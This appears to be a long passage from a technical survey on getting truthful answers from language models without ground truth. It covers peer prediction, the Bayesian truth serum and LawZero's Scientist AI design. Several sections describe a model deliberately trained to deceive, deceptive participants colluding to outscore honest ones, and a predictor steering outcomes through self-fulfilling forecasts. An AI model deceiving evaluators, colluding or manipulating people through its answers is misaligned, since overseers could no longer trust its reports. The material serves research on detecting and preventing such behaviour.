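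The experiments tested six models on forecasting questions, opinions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether to accept research papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for research papers and 0.103 for opinions. At 0.103, a claim that starts at 80% gains about 6 percentage points more per reasoning step than one that starts at 20%. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the average across subjects. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, no score differed significantly from zero.

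He, Shirado and colleagues found that scores further from zero went with larger squared errors in forecasting. This supports their interpretation of a positive score over a harmless one, in which the model's first answer is too cautious and further reasoning should make it more confident in the side it already favors. If the harmless explanation were right, more movement would go with better forecasts. They did not find the link between scores and errors for research papers, and opinions have no correct answers to test it against.

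Negative scores are harder to interpret. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) treats them as a sign of over-reaction, but noise also produces them. If a starting belief is rated too high by chance, the next change will look too low.

The researchers suggest that developers could also use the martingale score as a training objective. Using it alone would be risky because a model that never updates its beliefs scores exactly zero, so training would reward the most extreme form of the stubbornness that the score is meant to detect.

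### False beliefs that fit together

The imitator in the running case gives the popular misconception an 80% chance and the truth 20%. These add up to 100%, so a bettor has nothing to exploit. In larger sets of beliefs too, if every source's probabilities are coherent, their average is coherent, so a model can reproduce the average opinion perfectly without allowing a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and is still perfectly coherent.

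Requiring coherence can expose a shared error if the error conflicts with something else people believe. Suppose people give an 80% chance to the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and a 90% chance to the claim that nothing so narrow is visible from there. The claims can't both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 100%. The nearest coherent probabilities are 45% and 55%, which puts the misconception below 50%. But if people had been 90% sure of the misconception and 80% sure of the claim that contradicts it, the same correction would have left the misconception at 55%.

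A bettor who knew that the wall was invisible could profit from that remaining error only if someone checked the answer and paid out.

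## Scoring answers against other answers when no outcome arrives

For many questions, nobody will ever check the answer. Peer prediction instead rewards a source according to how well its answer helps predict other sources' answers, so a developer can calculate the reward from the answers alone.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest approach is to reward sources for agreeing with each other, but this discourages anyone with unusual information from reporting it. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, illustrate the problem with product reviews. Suppose half of all products are good and half are poor, and buyers have a good experience with a good product 85% of the time and with a poor one 45% of the time. A buyer who has a bad experience should suspect that the product is poor, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a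 good experience. If the review site pays for agreement, the disappointed buyer can expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good experience.

Under peer prediction, buyers still report only their own experience, but the site scores them differently:

1. It uses Bayes' rule to turn the buyer's report into a forecast of another buyer's report. A bad review becomes a 54% forecast of a good one, and a good review becomes a 71% forecast.
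2. It scores that forecast against the other buyer's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

The disappointed buyer believes the 54% forecast, so an honest report has a higher expected score than a false one (−0.69 versus −0.75 under the logarithmic score).

The site has to know how common good products are and how often each kind of product pleases a buyer, which it could estimate from past reviews. Buyers' experiences must also be independent of one another once the product's quality is fixed. Even then, honesty is only guaranteed to be a buyer's best strategy if the others are honest. Everyone being honest is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no buyer gains by changing strategy alone.

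There are other equilibria. Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms* gives the example of a group that agrees to always report "blue", whatever its members see. If every buyer in the example above reports a good experience whether or not they had one, each scores log 0.71, or −0.34. This is higher than the average of −0.63 for honest reporting, and no buyer gains by reporting something else, even though the reviews now contain no information.

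Miller and colleagues suggest two defenses against collusion. After the reports are in, the site can choose at random whose report to score each buyer against. It can also fund each buyer's payment from the other buyers, so the payments add up to zero and the buyers can't profit as a group if they all collude.

Methods that score answers against other answers have no general remedy for the "yes-man", an employee who has an opinion of a project and also some idea of what the boss thinks. If the company scores the employee's report against the boss's, no scoring rule will separate the employee's own opinion from their guess about the boss's. A language model trained on human writing can be in the same position, because it may have worked out an answer and also learned what people usually say.

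### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the need for the organizer to know any probabilities in advance. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. A respondent who gives answer k scores

log(x_k / ȳ_k) + Σ_j x_j · log(y_j / x_j),

where x_j is the share of people who gave answer j, y_j is the share that this respondent predicted, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The first term is positive if the respondent's answer was more common than people predicted. The second is a penalty for poor predictions, and it is zero for a perfect one. The general version multiplies the penalty by a constant. When the constant is 1, as here, the scores of all respondents add up to zero.

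On one shared-error question from the running case, 80% of respondents give the false answer and expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 20% know the right answer and are aware of the misconception, so they expect 80% of people to get it wrong.

| | Gives the false answer | Gives the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 80% | 20% |
| Score for the answer | −0.09 | 0.55 |
| Score for the predictions | −0.04 | 0 |
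| Total | −0.14 | 0.55 |

People who hold the misconception still have a reason to report it honestly. They expect 90% to give the false answer, but they expect the average prediction to be about 89%, because the few who disagree will predict a lower figure. They therefore expect their answer to be slightly more common than predicted. In general, honesty is an equilibrium if respondents start from the same prior and update it correctly, and if there are enough of them that one person's answer barely changes the totals.

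### The surprisingly popular answer

The data used to pay respondents can also be used to choose an answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes selecting the answer that is more popular than people predict. In the running case, the average prediction for the false answer is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80%, or 88%, but only 80% of respondents give it. The true answer has a predicted share of 12% and an actual share of 20%, so the rule selects it despite the four-to-one majority against it.

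The rule works because uncertainty pulls predictions away from the actual figures. Suppose 20% of people give the true answer, but only 5% would give it if it were false. Someone who knows both figures but not whether the answer is true will predict a share between them. A person who thinks the answer has a one-in-three chance of being true predicts 10%, and only someone certain of it predicts 20%. The average prediction therefore falls short of 20%, and the true answer is more popular than predicted. This requires respondents to have a realistic idea of how people would answer in each case, and an answer must be more common when it is true than when it is false.

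Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on US state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. According to MIT, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. Confidence doesn't reliably reveal misconceptions, because people who think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania can be as sure as those who know it is Harrisburg.

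The method assumes that somebody in the crowd has the relevant knowledge, as Seung acknowledged in comments that PsyPost reported. Suppose instead that the 20% who give the true answer are guessing and expect the crowd to split evenly, while the other 80% expect 85% of the crowd to agree with them.

| Question | False answer, predicted share | False answer, actual share | Rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
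| Shared error, and a minority knows better | 88% | 80% | the true answer |
| Shared error, and nobody knows better | 78% | 80% | the false answer |
| Scattered error | 33% | 30% | the true answer |

The last row assumes that those who are right expect 30% to err and those who are wrong expect 40% to agree with them. If everyone gives the false answer, the true answer has a share of zero and can't be surprisingly popular. With only five sources, this happens on 33% of the shared-error questions.

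No analysis of the votes alone can pass the third bar. The surprisingly popular rule still can, because it also uses people's predictions of others' answers, which contain information that the votes lack. Ordinary training data seldom include such predictions. A language model could generate them, but one that imitated people with perfect calibration would predict that 80% of them give the false answer, so neither answer would be more popular than predicted. The rule works only when predictions vary with what each person knows.

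### Substitutes for the missing outcome

Some mechanisms keep the ordinary scoring of forecasts but replace the outcome with an estimate of it. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) shows how to score forecasts against an unreliable stand-in for the truth and then remove the bias. If the stand-in z is wrong with probability e, whichever answer is true, the corrected score of a forecast p is

[(1 − e) · S(p, z) − e · S(p, not z)] / (1 − 2e),

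where S is a proper score, such as the Brier score. Suppose the true answer is yes, the forecast is 90% and e is 0.2. The corrected score is 0.257 when the stand-in gives the right answer and −1.077 when it gives the wrong one. The average is 0.8 × 0.257 − 0.2 × 1.077 = −0.01, exactly the Brier score that the forecast would have received from the truth.

Surrogate scoring uses a stand-in for the missing outcome and requires the stand-in's error rate. *Replication Markets* (2020), a project that asked people to forecast whether scientific findings would replicate, estimated both the stand-in and its error rates from all the participants' forecasts on many questions. The project's researchers note that without the true answers they can't say much about whether they have identified the best forecasters. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes both surrogate scoring and proxy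 scoring, which applies the ordinary score directly to a probability built from other people's forecasts.

An error rate averaged over many questions doesn't show which ones involve a misconception. A stand-in that is wrong 20% of the time overall may repeat the popular error on a particular question. If it does, a forecaster who gives the truth a 90% probability scores −1.077 on that question, and one who gives it 10% scores 0.257.

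*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that uses its final prediction in place of the outcome. People make predictions one after another, and after each one the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance whose prediction will be final. The market then scores almost everyone against the final prediction with a version of the logarithmic score, so they do best by forecasting what that prediction will be. Because the last participant has seen all the earlier predictions and has some information of their own, their forecast should be a reasonable proxy for the truth.

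*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that this is a form of sequential peer prediction, and questions settling a conventional market by its own closing price. Researchers once did this because the replications meant to settle the market took too long. The market had predicted 75% of the replication outcomes correctly, but its traders had expected real outcomes to determine their payments. If they had known that the closing price would determine them instead, they would have been trading an asset with no underlying value and could have made money by guessing that price.

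### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to train and evaluate language models. Several models, called participants, answer a question. Another model, called the expert although it can be much weaker, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert reads is the source, and the one whose answer it predicts is the target. The source scores

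log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 20% to 60%, the source scores log 3, or 1.10 nats. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source scores −0.69. Every participant acts as source for every other participant, and the final score is the average. The expert first sees both participants' answers to three earlier questions, to learn how they usually answer.

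Qiu and colleagues expect well-informed participants to score best because they can help the expert predict less informed ones. A student who solves a tricky problem can often guess the mistakes others will make, while a student who made one of those mistakes is less able to predict a correct solution.

Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree on the probability of every combination of personal answers. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. "Honest" here means that participants report their own answers, whether or not those answers are true. The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about another. When everyone is honest, a source's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, and distorting either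 answer can't increase it. A group that always says "blue" scores zero because one member's answer reveals nothing about another's.

A shared prior is unrealistic for models with different training data, so the second theorem lets priors differ, provided that they all come from the same population and don't differ without limit. Honesty is then almost an equilibrium, in that no participant can gain more than ε by deviating. With probability 1 − δ, this holds if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

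(16K / ε) · log(K / ε + |A| / δ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers. K is the sum of two limits, one on how much a participant's answer can reveal about another's and one on how far two priors can differ. For K = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem gives it little direct support.

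### Restoring truthfulness in a model trained to deceive

In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then scored answers from four copies of the original model, one of which had instructions to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. Finally, they trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The model regained most of its lost accuracy and did better than models trained on the verdicts of an AI judge, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

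Three of the four participants were honest, so the answers that predicted the others best were usually honest. The training also restored an ability that the original model had. When Qiu and colleagues applied it to an undamaged model, accuracy hardly changed. The result is good evidence that peer prediction can undo trained deception, but not that it can make a model more accurate than its peers.

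They also compared how well peer prediction and AI judges distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. The judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size. Peer prediction generally worked better as this size gap grew. They think this is because a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the source's answer, and a misleading source does more damage to its predictions.

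The advantage of a small expert varies. Another test measured how often an honest copy of a model outscored a deceptive copy of it. The rate ranged from 44% to 81% across pairs of experts and participants. A 7-billion-parameter expert with 1.5-billion-parameter participants reached 81%, about the same as a 360-million-parameter expert with 3-billion-parameter participants.

Collusion is a more serious weakness. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants outscored honest ones once they made up at least half of the group. A much smaller expert was more resistant to collusion, and with that expert a single participant would generally still have gained by switching to honesty. But the theorems cover only participants who deviate alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave protection against coordinated deception to future research.

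### Games and self-training among peers

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that gives no reward for uninformative answers. One model generates answers, and three discriminator models mark each answer correct or incorrect. For each pair of discriminators, the method splits the tasks into two halves and makes a two-by-two table for each half, counting how often each combination of marks occurs. The reward is the product of the two tables' determinants.

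Suppose each half has four tasks, and in each half two discriminators agree that two answers are correct and two are incorrect. Each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, so the reward is 16. If one discriminator marks everything correct, both determinants are zero and so is the reward. If one reverses every mark, both determinants are −4, but their product is still 16. The score therefore rewards informative marks without distinguishing a discriminator that is always right from one that is always wrong.

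The discriminators adjusted their marks over ten rounds to increase their reward, while the models' parameters stayed fixed. A majority vote of their final marks was right on 70.7% of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. Across four benchmarks, the gains over the best alternative ranged from 3.2 to 10.8 percentage points. The gains over the best single discriminator before the game were smaller, at 1.4 to 8.0 points. On GPQA, the hardest of the four, the final accuracy was 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

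Peer-predictive self-training does change the models' parameters. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer mathematics problems in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The last answer served as the reference. For every other model, they measured how much its answer increased the probability it gave to the reference:

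r = log p(reference | question, own answer) − log p(reference | question).

Each model then trained on its own answer with weight 1 / (1 + e^(r/3)). An answer with r = 3 has a weight of 0.27, and one with r = −3 has 0.73. The published loss makes a model's own answer more likely, so the larger weight reinforces the answers that predicted the reference worst, which is the opposite of what peer prediction would normally reward. Feng and colleagues instead describe the larger weight as a stronger correction for models out of line with the group.

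The method still raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three benchmarks. It also did better than training the models on majority-vote answers or on their own answers alone. These comparisons removed the exchange between models as well as the weights, so the gains may come from training models on answers they wrote after seeing other models' work.

| Benchmark | Best single model before | Majority vote before | Best single model after |
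|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous equations | 21.4% | 15.1% | 25.5% |
| MATH-500, numerical answers | 32.6% | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 85.8% | 72.9% | 90.2% |

Feng and colleagues point out that the best model after training beats the original majority vote. But that model also beat the vote before training, because the two weaker models made the vote worse. The models also trained on the test questions, though without the answers, so the results don't show how well the improvement carries over to new questions.

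### From an honest answer to a true one

An honest source can still be wrong, and the peer prediction score can favor a source with false beliefs over one that knows better.

In the running case, suppose half the questions produce scattered errors and half produce shared ones, and that yes and no are correct equally often. The expert has learned how often a source's answers match the target's, but it can't tell which kind of question it has been given. The table shows the average score, in nats, when the target is a typical source.

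| Source | Accuracy | Peer prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true answer | 100% | 0.005 |
| Typical source, reporting honestly | 45% | 0.034 |
| Always gives the most common answer | 50% | 0.131 |

The perfectly accurate source scores almost nothing because the target agrees with it only 45% of the time, so its answers barely help predict the target's. The typical source matches the target 63% of the time because the two share misconceptions. A model that always gives the popular answer matches it 75% of the time and scores 26 times as much as the accurate source. If a model knew both the truth and the popular answer, training on this score would teach it to give the popular answer even when that answer is false. The theorems don't rule this out because they assume each participant has only one personal answer. They don't cover a participant that can choose between reporting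 what it believes and reporting what it expects others to say.

A better expert would remove the penalty for being right but still wouldn't give true answers an advantage. If the expert could recognize misconceptions, it could infer from a true answer that the target had probably given the false one. The accurate source and the popular-answer source would then both score 0.137, since the expert could infer either answer from the other.

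Experiments by Qiu and colleagues show some signs of this problem. The correlation between a model's average peer prediction score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In a test on individual answers, the score's correlation with correctness was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. An AI judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Correlations with a right-or-wrong variable tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the negative one. Shared errors are one possible cause, though the researchers did not test for them.

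Using several models doesn't provide independent evidence if they learned the same mistakes. When yes and no answers are equally common, two models that always agree on yes-or-no questions score an average of log 2, or 0.69 nats, against each other, which is the highest possible average regardless of how often they are wrong.

Chen and colleagues assume that their discriminators' marks are independent once the true answer is fixed, because the models run separately. This stops the models from copying each other, but it doesn't remove errors they learned from similar training data. Two of the three discriminators belong to the Qwen family, and one of those also generated the answers.

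## Estimating a Bayesian posterior over explanations of what people say

A model can treat everything people say as evidence to be explained, instead of scoring their answers against each other. If many travel writers say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, they may do so because it is true or because they copied one another. A model that estimates the probability of each explanation also estimates how likely the claim is to be true.

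This is the idea behind Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) outlined the design, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) set it out formally. The design's central model, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true.

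### Turning claims into records

The first step, contextualization, rewrites the training data so that every record is true even if the claim inside it is false. There are two kinds of record:

- A **factual observation** gives a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement.
- A **communication act** says that a particular source said something, and includes the place and date.

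Suppose a travel guide from 2005 contains the sentence "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon". An ordinary language model would train on that sentence unchanged. Contextualization turns it into "Travel guide G stated in 2005: The Great Wall is visible from the Moon", which is true because the guide did state it. Whether the wall is visible becomes a latent variable, a quantity that the model has to infer because nobody observes it directly. An astronaut's remark that the wall can't be seen from the Moon would enter the data as another communication act, while a measurement of the wall's width would enter as a fact.

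Anything that isn't a measurement, computation or proof becomes a communication act by default. This includes greetings, opinions and most scientific theories, so the Predictor doesn't have to accept the scientific consensus. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Every copy would make an ordinary language model more likely to repeat the sentence, but after contextualization, the Predictor would mostly learn about the people who wrote the copies.

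Contextualization still requires some judgments about truth, because the Predictor treats a factual record as certain. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the claim that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Most texts containing these sentences report what scientists have concluded, so a person or program has to decide whether the conclusions are well enough established to count as facts. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors and suggest checks on data quality. They specify what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

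### How an unlabeled truth gets a training signal

For each record of a source asserting X, the design requires "X is true" to be one of the latent variables that explain the record. The system proposes the other variables, such as the source's motives or whether the source copied the claim.

A small example shows how this can train a model's belief about X without a label. Suppose the model gives X a probability p, and the source would assert X with probability a if X is true and b if X is false. The model then gives the record a probability of ap + b(1 − p). If training minimizes the log loss on the record, each step changes the model's log odds of X in proportion to

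ap / (ap + b(1 − p)) − p.

The first term is the probability of X after taking the record into account, and p is the probability before. With p = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the difference is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so training makes the model more confident in X. A source has no effect if it is equally likely to assert X whether X is true or false (a = b), and it makes the model less confident if it is more likely to assert X when X is false (a < b).

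A better belief about X also improves predictions of what other people will say. At p = 0.5, the model assigns a 60% probability to a second source of the same kind asserting X. After the model raises p to 0.75, that probability becomes 75%.

Dawid and Skene's method for combining labels also treats the true answer as a latent variable, but assumes that sources err independently. Scientist AI is meant to consider many explanations of the same statements, including copying, bias and deceit. Its answers therefore depend on what it infers about a and b, which nobody supplies either.

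Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be central to the best explanations because one fact can account for many records. For example, a chemical compound's toxicity can explain laboratory measurements, warnings in several languages and the behavior of people who handle it. A theory containing only facts about who said what would have to explain each of these separately. They treat this expectation as an assumption to test experimentally.

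### The posterior as a training target

Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior probability, which is its probability after taking the data into account:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) · P(data | theory).

The prior, P(theory), halves with every extra bit needed to describe the theory, so shorter theories start out more probable. Suppose one theory is that travel guide writers checked a claim independently, and another is that they copied it from each other. If the copying theory takes 10 more bits to describe, it starts out 1,024 times less probable. But if the guides share odd phrases that are a million times more likely under the copying theory, that theory ends up about 1,000 times more probable than the other.

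The ideal system answers a question by averaging the answers implied by all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If one theory has a probability of 80% and implies a 5% chance that a drug is harmful, and another has a probability of 20% and implies a 90% chance, the answer is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%. A model trained in the ordinary way often settles on a single theory that fits the data, and might report 5%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this kind of overconfidence as a safety hazard.

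In the formal version, P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records. The target for a statement y under conditions x is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J that is zero if the Predictor Q matches this posterior on every query, and positive otherwise:

J(Q) = 0 if and only if Q(y | x) = Pₙ(y | x) for every query.

This objective avoids a weakness of contrast-consistent search, whose loss is zero for any property that divides the questions in two. Here only one set of answers, the posterior, has zero loss, but the posterior can be wrong if the data are misleading or the prior is poor. It is also undefined for questions that contradict the data, so the objective doesn't constrain the answers to those questions.

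A trained Predictor will only approximate the posterior, and the most dangerous errors are confident ones. Bengio and colleagues define epistemic caution to cover this case. For a tolerance ρ, the Predictor fails on a query if

- Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 but Pₙ(y | x) < 1 − ρ, or
- Q(y | x) < ρ/2 but Pₙ(y | x) > ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, an answer above 95% is a failure if the posterior is below 90%, and an answer below 5% is a failure if the posterior is above 10%. A Predictor is epistemically cautious if the share of queries on which it fails approaches zero as training continues, whatever the value of ρ.

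Bengio and colleagues prove that the Predictor has this property, but most of the result follows from their assumption that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the queries it will receive. Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between the answer and the posterior, so convergence makes failures rare. The result still allows overconfident answers to unusual queries. It also measures caution against the posterior instead of the truth, so a Predictor that assigns 99% probability to a false statement passes if the posterior assigns it the same probability.

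### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor can answer a question directly or reason through intermediate statements. A second model, the Explainer, chooses these statements, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true.

For example, the Predictor might at first give a 30% probability that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The Explainer then proposes the relevant statement "From the Moon, the unaided eye cannot make out anything less than 10 kilometers wide". Suppose the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 95%, and gives the wall a 1% chance of being visible if the statement is true and a 50% chance if it is false. The new answer is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3.5%. Many intermediate statements would produce too many combinations to add up, so the system samples some of them and averages the results.

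If the Predictor's probabilities were coherent, the Explainer's choice of statements would not matter, because averaging over both possibilities would give the original 30%. The change to 3.5% shows that the Predictor's first answer conflicted with its answers to the other questions. The training objective is meant to penalize such conflicts, so that explanations improve the Predictor's direct answers too.

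Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the two models the estimator and the generator, argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator can propose a misleading argument, provided the estimator judges each step correctly. An argument whose steps don't support its conclusion should then have little effect on the final probability. This protection is weaker if the estimator has the same misconception as the generator.

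### Approximating a posterior that nobody can calculate

Calculating the posterior exactly would mean summing over every possible explanation, and three hundred yes-or-no latent variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Older sampling methods search through the explanations again for every new question, which can be very slow. Amortized inference instead trains a neural network once, then uses it to quickly approximate the answer to each later question.

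One way to estimate this posterior is with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds an explanation piece by piece. Training makes it produce each explanation z with a probability q(z) proportional to a reward R(z). If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the network samples from the posterior. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one or a few high-scoring explanations, while a GFlowNet should produce all the plausible ones in proportion to their posterior probability.

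Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, applied this to language models. Their loss compares each explanation z with shorter versions z′ that stop early, and adds up terms of the form

(log [q(z) / q(z′)] − log [R(z) / R(z′)])².

Turning the two rewards into probabilities would mean dividing both by the sum over all explanations. Nobody can calculate that sum, but it cancels out of the ratio of the rewards. If z has three times the reward of z′ but the network produces them equally often, the term is (log 3)², or about 1.21. It falls to zero when the network produces z three times as often as z′. If all such terms are zero, the network samples exactly in proportion to the reward. The method therefore meets a requirement like the one on J, even though the posterior isn't known in advance.

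In a simple test, Hu and colleagues asked a model with six billion parameters for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The model produced some numbers much more often than others. Reward-maximizing training taught it to give valid numbers but left this imbalance in place, while GFlowNet training almost eliminated it. The KL divergence from an even distribution, a measure of how much two distributions differ, fell from 3.37 to less than 0.0001.

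They then treated a model's written reasoning as a latent variable linking a question to its answer. With ten labeled examples, GFlowNet training beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points at telling subjective sentences from objective ones. This is good evidence that a language model can learn to sample varied explanations. But the examples came with correct answers, so the result is not evidence that the method finds truth without labels.

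The reward in these experiments was also the probability the language model assigned to the text of the question, reasoning and answer. A popular argument for a false conclusion could therefore earn a high reward. Scientist AI would instead use the probability that a statement is true, which does not depend on how people usually word it. For example, "it is raining" and "rain is falling" have different probabilities as text but describe the same event.

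*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites earlier research that used GFlowNets to sample small causal models that explain a set of data. It acknowledges that the theories in that research were short and specialized, and that the networks were much smaller than leading AI models. A network can also have a low loss on the explanations it has tried and still miss a good one it never tried. The proposed remedy is to include every theory that scientists have already put forward, which doesn't help if nobody has thought of the right theory.

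The same paper argues that more computing power would steadily bring the network closer to the posterior, even without new data. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can train on games generated from the rules. Similarly, a system with good theories of the world could generate its own practice questions. The 2026 paper still lists approximating the posterior efficiently as a problem for future work.

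### The same text under next-token prediction

Suppose 80% of writers who discuss the matter say that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. A language model trained on their text does best by continuing a similar text with that claim 80% of the time. The Predictor would also do best to answer 80% if asked whether the next writer will make the claim. But it separately estimates the probability that the wall is visible, and that estimate could be 3% without making its prediction about the writer any worse.

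Instructing a language model to state only the truth doesn't make it produce this second answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that people who are told to be truthful still lie or make mistakes, so a model that imitates people well would sometimes respond to such an instruction with a falsehood.

In the vault example, the human simulator and the direct translator answer these two questions. Scientist AI is meant to separate them by wording facts in one form and communication acts in another. Bengio and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since the Predictor may have knowledge it can't express in language.

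They argue that contextualizing the data loses nothing a language model could have learned. A user could recover a next-token prediction by asking the Predictor how likely it is that a given text continued with each possible token. Their full design trains the Predictor from scratch because an existing language model might bring human goals and habits of imitation with it. The 2025 paper also proposes a shorter-term version that fine-tunes an existing model to estimate the risks of another system's actions.

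### Training without feedback from consequences

A Predictor could learn to mislead people if training rewarded it for the effects of its answers. These effects include approval and the accuracy of a self-fulfilling forecast, like the one that made the bank fail.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this motive. The objective, the updates to the model and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on what happens, or might happen, when people see the answers. The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, which can include the outcomes of past events. If its answers later affect the world, developers can record the results only in a new dataset for a later training run.

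The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers. During training, it responds to questions such as "If you answered 80%, how likely would the bank be to fail?", for several possible answers. Training penalizes errors in these forecasts, but not bad outcomes. A separate program, the scaffold, makes the decisions about consequences. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much harm an answer could do and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

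Bengio and colleagues also state the property mathematically. If two possible futures are equivalent under the prior, swapping them throughout a question should not change the Predictor's answer. They prove that the exact posterior has this property. They also require the training process to treat such futures alike, although a Predictor may make errors during training that favor one future over the other.

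Their example is a counter that moves one step left or right at a time, where any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right becomes accurate once it is published. A predictor could steer the counter to +5 by forecasting that a step to the right is likely from every position below +5. It would then have to favor a step to the right at both −3 and +3. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because left and right are mirror images. If it favors right at −3, it must favor left by the same amount at +3. It could still steer the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image, so consequence invariance rules out only some kinds of steering.

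Even without a reward for misleading people, training could still produce a model that does so by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most C · R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training and C is an upper bound on how much training can multiply that share. They argue that both numbers should be small, but neither can be calculated in practice.

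### What LawZero has proved and built

The formal paper distinguishes what the design requires from what its mathematics establishes.

| Part of the design | Status in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| Contextualized training data | Required, with no finished algorithm |
| An objective that is zero only at the posterior | Required |
| "X is true" as a latent variable behind "S said X" | Required |
| Facts dominate the best explanations, and the Predictor understands them as intended | Assumed, with informal arguments |
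| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The Predictor is epistemically cautious | Proved, if its answers converge to the posterior |
| Training rarely produces a dangerous Predictor | Bound proved, if training doesn't greatly increase the share of dangerous ones |

The paper contains no experiments. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way and that LawZero was testing each component at increasing scales. The one experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page studies whether existing language models can detect noise added to their internal activations, so it doesn't test the design. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

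Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests for a future Predictor. Researchers could ask about the same claim in its factual form and as something a person said, and check that the answers differ where they should. They could also check that rewording or translating a question doesn't change the answer. The hardest proposed test would use subjects on which the training data contain mostly communication acts and few measurements or proofs, because the Predictor would have little besides people's claims to teach it what "true" means there.

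## When the posterior can correct an error that all sources share

Suppose five travel guides all make a claim X, for example that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Each guide is right 70% of the time, and X had even odds before anyone read them. If the guides err independently, each multiplies the odds of X by 0.7/0.3, which brings the probability of X to 98.6%. If all five copied one source, they count as one guide, and the probability is 70%. Then someone makes a measurement whose result is twenty times more likely if X is false than if X is true.

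| What the model assumes about the guides | Probability of X before the measurement | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| They err independently | 98.6% | 77.6% |
| Independence and copying are equally likely | 74.2% | 12.6% |
| All five copied one source | 70.0% | 10.4% |

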